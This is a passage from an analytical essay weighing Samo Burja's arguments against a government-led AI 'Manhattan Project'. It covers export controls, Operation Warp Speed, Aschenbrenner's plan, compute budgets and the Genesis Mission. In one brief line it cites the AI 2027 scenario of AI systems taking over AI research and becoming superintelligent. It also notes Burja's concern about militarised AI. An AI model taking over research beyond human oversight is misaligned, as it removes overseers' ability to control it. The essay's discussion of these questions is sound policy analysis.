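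It isn't clear how much we can learn from either example about a new Manhattan Project, because both involved building under ordinary peacetime rules. Groves didn't work under those rules, since his project had priority for scarce materials and could take the land it needed. The Pittsburgh bridge suggests that American officials can still move fast once someone with authority declares an emergency, so Burja would have to show that they would fail even then.

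### Blocking a sale to China

Burja thinks the government gets some things right. In mid-2026, in The Singularity's *The AI Boom Is Actually an Industrial Revolution*, he praised the first Trump administration for blocking the sale of ASML's machines to China in 2018. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Burja said that if China had got them, its main chipmaker, SMIC, would have caught up with TSMC and the US would have no advantage in AI. When the interviewer asked whether the decision was luck, Burja said he thought there was "someone there who understood the stakes", because nobody stumbles into a decision like that, especially about a foreign company.

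His date is about right. American officials began pressing the Dutch government in 2018, and the Dutch, who issue the export licences, let ASML's licence lapse the following year.

Burja had been much harsher about the Biden administration's 2022 controls on chip exports. He told The Cognitive Revolution that they were "too little, too late" and in effect a subsidy for Chinese chipmakers. A Chinese company now had to beat only the weakened version of Nvidia's best chip that could still be sold in China, and dozens of large Chinese technology companies were ready to buy from a company that did.

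These two judgments can both be right, because refusing to sell chips to China creates demand for Chinese chips, but that demand is hard to meet if China can't buy the machines to make them. The 2022 controls also restricted chipmaking equipment, so the objection about subsidies applies to only part of them. The dates are harder to reconcile. In 2024 Burja suggested that controls might have kept China from developing cutting-edge chips if the US had introduced them in about 2010. In 2026 he credited a 2018 decision with preserving the entire American lead. He may have changed his mind about how much time China had lost.

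The praise fits Burja's emphasis on key people. On his theory, a government full of dead players can still do something clever if one capable person gets into the right position. But he doesn't name the person, and he infers from the decision's success that somebody understood the stakes. The evidence would be much stronger if we knew who had pushed for the decision and what they had predicted at the time.

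The ASML case is also weak evidence about big projects, because persuading one ally to withhold one licence takes a handful of officials and some diplomatic pressure, while building the bomb took new factories and a huge workforce.

### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and deliver Covid-19 vaccines, is a better test because the government had to get something made. Burja doesn't seem to have discussed it, so he might not accept the comparison.

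The Trump administration launched the programme in May 2020 as a partnership with private companies. Moncef Slaoui, an immunologist who had run vaccine research at a large drug company, led the science, and General Gustave Perna ran the logistics. The programme aimed to get a vaccine to 300 million Americans. The 433rd Airlift Wing's *Operation Warp Speed Refines Vaccine Delivery Plan* (2020) describes how military planners worked out the details with experts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The government backed several vaccines at once and paid companies to start making doses before anyone knew which vaccines worked. The Manhattan Project had made the same kind of bet by pursuing several ways of producing bomb material at once.

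*The inside scoop on Operation Warp Speed* (Nguyen, 2020) reports that spending on the program had reached nearly $10 billion by November 2020. The You On AI Field Guide's *Operation Warp Speed* puts the total at about $18 billion, including nearly $1 billion for Moderna to develop its vaccine and a $2 billion advance order with Pfizer. The Manhattan Project cost nearly $30 billion in 2020 prices.

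Regulators authorised the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines in December 2020. Blair (2022) says in *How Operation Warp Speed Got Vaccines Out in Less Than a Year* that such work would normally take four or five years. But officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of the year, and only about 3 million had received a dose. Even a favourable commentary, the Wall Street Journal's *Why Operation Warp Speed Worked*, acknowledges that bottlenecks in delivery developed in different states.

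Warp Speed's success counts strongly against the view that the US government can no longer run an urgent technical project, but less strongly against Burja's theory. Warp Speed was a new organisation with a clear goal and two experienced people in charge, and it left the research and manufacturing mostly to private companies. Burja could say that it succeeded because the government did roughly what he recommends. It was also public, so it doesn't test his claims about secret projects.

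Scientists had already worked on the technology behind both vaccines for decades, and Moderna had a design in January 2020, months before Warp Speed existed. Pfizer took no federal money for development. Warp Speed mostly paid for trials, factories and doses, which an existing drug industry could provide. Groves had to create much of his industry from nothing, so Warp Speed is better evidence that the government can buy things quickly than that it could build another Oak Ridge.

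Operation Warp Speed was also very short. The Biden administration took over the work and dropped the name in early 2021, less than a year after the launch. Nobody had to find a successor to Slaoui who could keep the organisation going for another decade, and its contractors had little time to start lobbying for its survival the way NASA's contractors did after Apollo.

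## What Burja advises for AI instead of a Manhattan Project

The best-known argument for a national AI project, a government-led effort to build the most advanced AI, comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In 2024 he predicted in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that the US would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Aschenbrenner expects the AI companies to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture that works with the Pentagon much as Boeing does, and he doesn't think the government has to nationalise them. He also expects Congress to spend trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

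Aschenbrenner thinks private companies can't keep their models from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should command what may become the most powerful weapon in the world. He also doubts that competing startups would slow down when safety required it. With a clear lead, the US could offer other countries, including non-democracies, a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own projects. But he doesn't take it for granted that the government would run the project competently. He calls this perhaps the most important open question and asks people who study American research institutions to work on it.

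Burja, who studies institutions professionally, rejects the plan. He gave his reasons on The Cognitive Revolution in 2024, in response to a summary of the plan by the host, Nathan Labenz. In that summary, the US makes its offer to China from a position of decisive advantage, but Aschenbrenner's chapter doesn't name China as a recipient of the offer.

### Working backwards through the plan

Burja started with the last step, the shared benefits, and said China wouldn't believe the offer. He thinks the US let Germany and Japan rebuild after the Second World War because it wanted to contain the Soviet Union. Without the Soviet threat, he said, Germany might have been stripped of its industry in 1946.

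His example suggests that a country will share wealth when it gets something in return. In this case, the US would get other countries to stop building their own superintelligence (AI much smarter than people). But if the US makes the offer only once it is far ahead, it no longer needs much from China and can break the deal with few consequences. Aschenbrenner models the offer on Atoms for Peace and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which helped spread civilian nuclear technology but worked best with countries that had no bomb and weren't rivals of the US. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control and built its own bomb.

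Before making the offer, the US would use its lead to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Burja asked "Who is we?" and which forces inside the government would produce an accurate scientific understanding of alignment, then get committees to act on it rationally. The only alternative he mentioned was a benevolent dictator of AI, who would in effect rule the planet. In *The AI Boom Is Actually an Industrial Revolution*, his 2026 interview on the podcast Buying Into the Singularity, he made a similar complaint about Anthropic, an AI company he otherwise admires. He summed up its thesis as bad people will build AI if good people don't, and replied that "everyone thinks they're the good people".

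This is a good question, but it is just as hard to answer for private companies. Aschenbrenner isn't confident that officials would handle the problem well either, but he thinks leaving superintelligence to startups is closer to "praying for the best". Burja didn't say who should judge whether an AI system is safe, which he would have to do to answer Aschenbrenner.

Burja next objected to hardening American AI against China. He argued that doing this thoroughly would mean hardening it against Americans too, because somebody would leak the secrets, as Edward Snowden leaked the National Security Agency's, and the government would then have to scrub them from the whole Western internet. This seems exaggerated. Aschenbrenner proposes vetting and monitoring the researchers, making them work in secure rooms and guarding the data centres, which would be unpleasant for the researchers but would not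 affect everyone else's internet. Burja would accept hardened military systems as long as commercial ones stayed open.

Burja is more persuasive about what happens when the government and the AI companies become partners. He says laws restrain powerful organisations only if other powerful organisations back them up. A merged national project would remove some of those other organisations. Aschenbrenner relies on the constitution, the courts and the habits of the armed forces, and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's leaders. Those checks have a long record, but nobody has tried them on an organisation that controls superintelligence.

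Finally, Burja thinks military framing would make AI more dangerous. Generals would ask for weapons, and developers would train systems to win zero-sum and adversarial games before working out how to make them safe. "Skynet is not just a movie", he said, referring to the murderous military computer in the Terminator films. "It's a Pentagon pitch deck at this point." He also claimed that when the US and the Soviet Union banned biological weapons, each told its scientists to develop worse ones in case the other was cheating. The Soviet Union did expand a huge secret programme after signing the 1972 treaty, but the US had renounced such weapons in 1969 and there is no good evidence that it went back to them.

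### An AI DARPA and a zone for chip plants

Burja advised the US to compete with China economically and to expect this to take fifty years. He thinks China's leaders hope to win the geopolitical contest by winning the economic one, and that talk of national security will only encourage them to arm. He favors bargaining between the two countries over trade, "splitting the global economic pie". He also thinks the US would lose a race to build hardware if one started now. He called the US the industrial peer of Germany, not of China, and pointed out that China could destroy Taiwan's chip industry without conquering the island.

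For research, he suggested an agency like DARPA that works only on AI. DARPA has no laboratories of its own. It hires about a hundred programme managers, mostly from universities, companies and other parts of government, for terms of three to five years. Each manager picks a technical problem, pays outside teams to work on it and can drop the teams that make no progress. When the manager's term ends, a successor brings other ideas. The managers have a lot of discretion, so it matters a great deal who they are. Burja would let effective altruists, whose movement takes AI risk very seriously, fill at most half of the posts, and he'd apply the same limit to their opponents who want to speed AI up. He said people in AI are "pursuing their end of the world cosmologies", and that the believers in any single one shouldn't run the agency.

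This fits awkwardly with his general theory, in which a founder looks for delegates who share the founder's goals. Burja might say that fixed terms make disagreement tolerable, since a badly chosen manager will be gone in a few years. DARPA is also an odd model for someone who warns against military AI, because it is part of the Pentagon.

His industrial proposals are more ambitious. He wants the federal government to pick one place, probably a port city, and get "every single regulation out of the way" so that companies could build chip plants there quickly. He mentioned Virginia, which already has many data centres, and thought California might be too difficult. The government would then buy the chips, since they'd cost more than Asian ones and private customers wouldn't pay the difference. He also wants far more electricity generation. Labour is a small part of its cost, so high American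 wages are less of a handicap there than in making chips.

These plans need different things from the government. An AI DARPA is probably the easiest, as the US has already copied DARPA for intelligence, energy and health. Buying chips in advance resembles what Operation Warp Speed did with vaccines, except that the orders would have to continue through several elections. Supplying more electricity mostly requires officials to give permission, and AI companies are already installing their own gas turbines because the grid can't supply enough.

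The zone is the hardest of these proposals to carry out. Local building codes, which Burja blames for delays at TSMC's plant in Arizona, aren't federal rules, so the federal government would need a state's cooperation. Congress would also have to favour that state over the other forty-nine. Burja calls this "extremely politically difficult", and CHIPS Act subsidies went to plants in Arizona, Ohio, Texas, New York and elsewhere. Burja doesn't ask the government to run a giant project, but his main industrial proposal still requires Congress to resist the pressure that he thinks ruined NASA.

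### Scientists, computing power and timelines

In 2024 Burja thought people overvalued computing power. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he would bet on the company with the best AI scientists over the one that had raised the most money for chips. He reasoned that AI engineering had got ahead of theory. Nobody could say why large models worked, so he saw each big training run as an experiment, like a run of a particle accelerator, that might hit a scientific barrier at any time. He thought the "scaling laws", which relate a model's performance to the computing and data used to train it, had already failed in several ways. This is why he wanted an agency for science. DARPA's budget of roughly $4 billion a year could support many mathematicians but wouldn't buy one of the largest data centres.

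By mid-2026 his views had changed considerably. On Buying Into the Singularity, he said that, for now, progress would probably need at least a hundredfold increase in computing. He called the build-out "kind of a mega project" and compared it to the pyramids. He also said that AI coding was "quite real", whereas in 2024 he had complained that AI agents became incoherent.

The reversal is only partial. In 2024 he said that a hardware race was possible and that the US should keep enough industry to compete in one, and in 2026 he still allowed that a new design might make AI ten or fifty times better without special hardware. But the two views support different policies. A small agency could make a real difference if scientists matter most, but if AI needs a hundred times more computing, chip plants and electricity matter much more than the agency.

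Burja also liked that scaling requires a long chain of suppliers, each with some hold over the next: ASML over TSMC, TSMC over Nvidia, and Nvidia over Anthropic. Nobody in the chain can do much alone. He thinks a single company under a live player could advance about as fast as today's competing companies do, but with far fewer constraints. He didn't apply this to a national AI project, but it seems to count against one, since Aschenbrenner's merger would put the leading AI companies under a single command.

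The suppliers can slow an AI company down, but they may not be much of a safeguard because they make their money when it speeds up. Burja compared Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a central banker who can punish bad actors, then said Huang's mandate is "to increase GPU demand as much as humanly possible". (GPUs are the chips that train and run AI.) Someone with that mandate is unlikely to withhold chips from a good customer because its models look unsafe.

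Timelines matter even more to his argument. In 2024 Burja offered to bet anyone that superintelligence was not five years away, a period that ends in the second half of 2029. He admitted that trying to slow China down might make sense if superintelligence were that close, but thought it made no sense if it was 20 or 200 years away. In 2026 he estimated that our civilisation has a 30% chance of ever reaching the singularity, but he gave no date, so we can't tell from this estimate whether he would still make the bet.

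Some forecasters would bet against Burja. In his chapter, Aschenbrenner projects that superintelligence will arrive by 2030, which would make the bet close. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes AI taking over AI research and soon becoming superintelligent. Burja will lose the bet if events go roughly that way.

He would also have to give up much of his industrial advice. TSMC's Arizona plant took about four years from announcement to volume production, so even plants built quickly could come too late, and a fifty-year competition would be irrelevant. His objections to the national project would mostly still apply. The US would still have trouble making a credible promise to China, and somebody would still have to decide whether the AI was safe, with less time to do it.

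### The money is already there

A Manhattan Project suggests a sum that only a government could spend. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimate what that sum would be today. The country spent 0.4% of its GDP on the bomb project in its peak year, and the same share of today's GDP is about $122 billion. It spent 0.8% on NASA at the peak of Apollo, or about $244 billion today. These figures are much larger than the original budgets adjusted for inflation, because the economy has grown so much since then. Share of GDP is the better guide to how serious the effort was, because it measures how much of its income the country gave up.

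Private companies have already passed both. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on capital investments in 2025, and early in 2026 they announced plans to spend about $650 billion that year. Some of this goes to warehouses and ordinary computing, and some is spent abroad. But even if only half of the 2026 figure is for AI in the US, that is $325 billion, or more than 1% of GDP.

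A national project would therefore change who controls the computing more than how much of it there is. Berg and Ho estimate that putting the country's AI chips under one organisation would alone bring forward the growth of the largest training runs by about a year. They estimate that three years of spending at Apollo's level would allow a training run of about 10<sup>29</sup> arithmetic operations, some 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4 and about two years ahead of the trend in mid-2025. They assume that 80% of the money goes on hardware, that chips improve by 30% a year, and that the run uses all of them for 100 days at 40% of their capacity.

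Berg and Ho think power wouldn't stop the project. The training run would need about 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but developers had already planned more new gas-fired capacity than that for 2027, and the president could use the Defense Production Act to give the project priority. Berg and Ho say they assume political support, which is what Burja doubts, so their calculation can't settle whether he is right. It does show that he can't dismiss the project as physically impossible or unaffordable.

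### The Genesis Mission and the Super Intelligence Force

So far, the government has used the Manhattan Project's name more than its methods. In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which the Department of Energy leads. According to Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data*, the order describes the AI race as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". But the mission is meant to use AI for research rather than to build the most advanced AI. Its goal, according to the launch statement that Los Alamos National Laboratory published, is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

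Darío Gil, a former head of research at IBM who is now the Department of Energy's under secretary for science, directs the Genesis Mission. Its platform is built on the American Science Cloud, which lets researchers across the national laboratories share data, train models and control instruments, according to NLR's *Genesis Mission*. The department also pays outside teams. In July 2026 it chose 278 projects involving 342 institutions, with $60 million going to work on nuclear energy, according to the news agency ANI's *US DOE Unveils 278 AI-Driven Science Projects Under Genesis Mission* (2026). By October the first year's total was 297, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

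Before the first awards, the think tank IFP published *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, which objected to the mission's 26 official challenges on the grounds that "the Manhattan Project had one goal, not 26". It urged the department to choose fewer, partly so that the department could explain to Congress what the money was for. An executive order can't appropriate money, and Congress was still debating whether to provide more. A year after the launch, Gil was denying reports that his office had diverted other research funds to Genesis (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

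Burja doesn't seem to have commented on Genesis, but he would probably recognise one detail. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) advertises that applications came from all 50 states. Geographic spread is less of a problem here than it would be for a rocket. Nobody knows which uses of AI in science will work, so making a few hundred modest bets in many places is quite sensible, and closer to DARPA's approach than to that of Los Alamos. It is too early to judge the results. Gil promised FedScoop a first working version and "quite a lot of results this year", but awards are only a start, and scientific productivity is hard to measure even over a decade.

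On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a second body, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal work on AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its members as Clayton, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. The week before, Trump had said AI executives had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that he didn't say what powers the task force would have. Reports of the announcement mentioned no budget.

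On paper, the task force looks more like Briggs's uranium committee of 1939 than anything Groves ran. All four members have other large jobs, and any power they have over AI companies comes from the president. Aschenbrenner expected the government to begin slowly, and gave the uranium committee as his example, so a weak task force in 2026 doesn't refute his forecast for 2027 or 2028. Burja would worry instead that the force's leader comes from the intelligence agencies and another member from the Pentagon.
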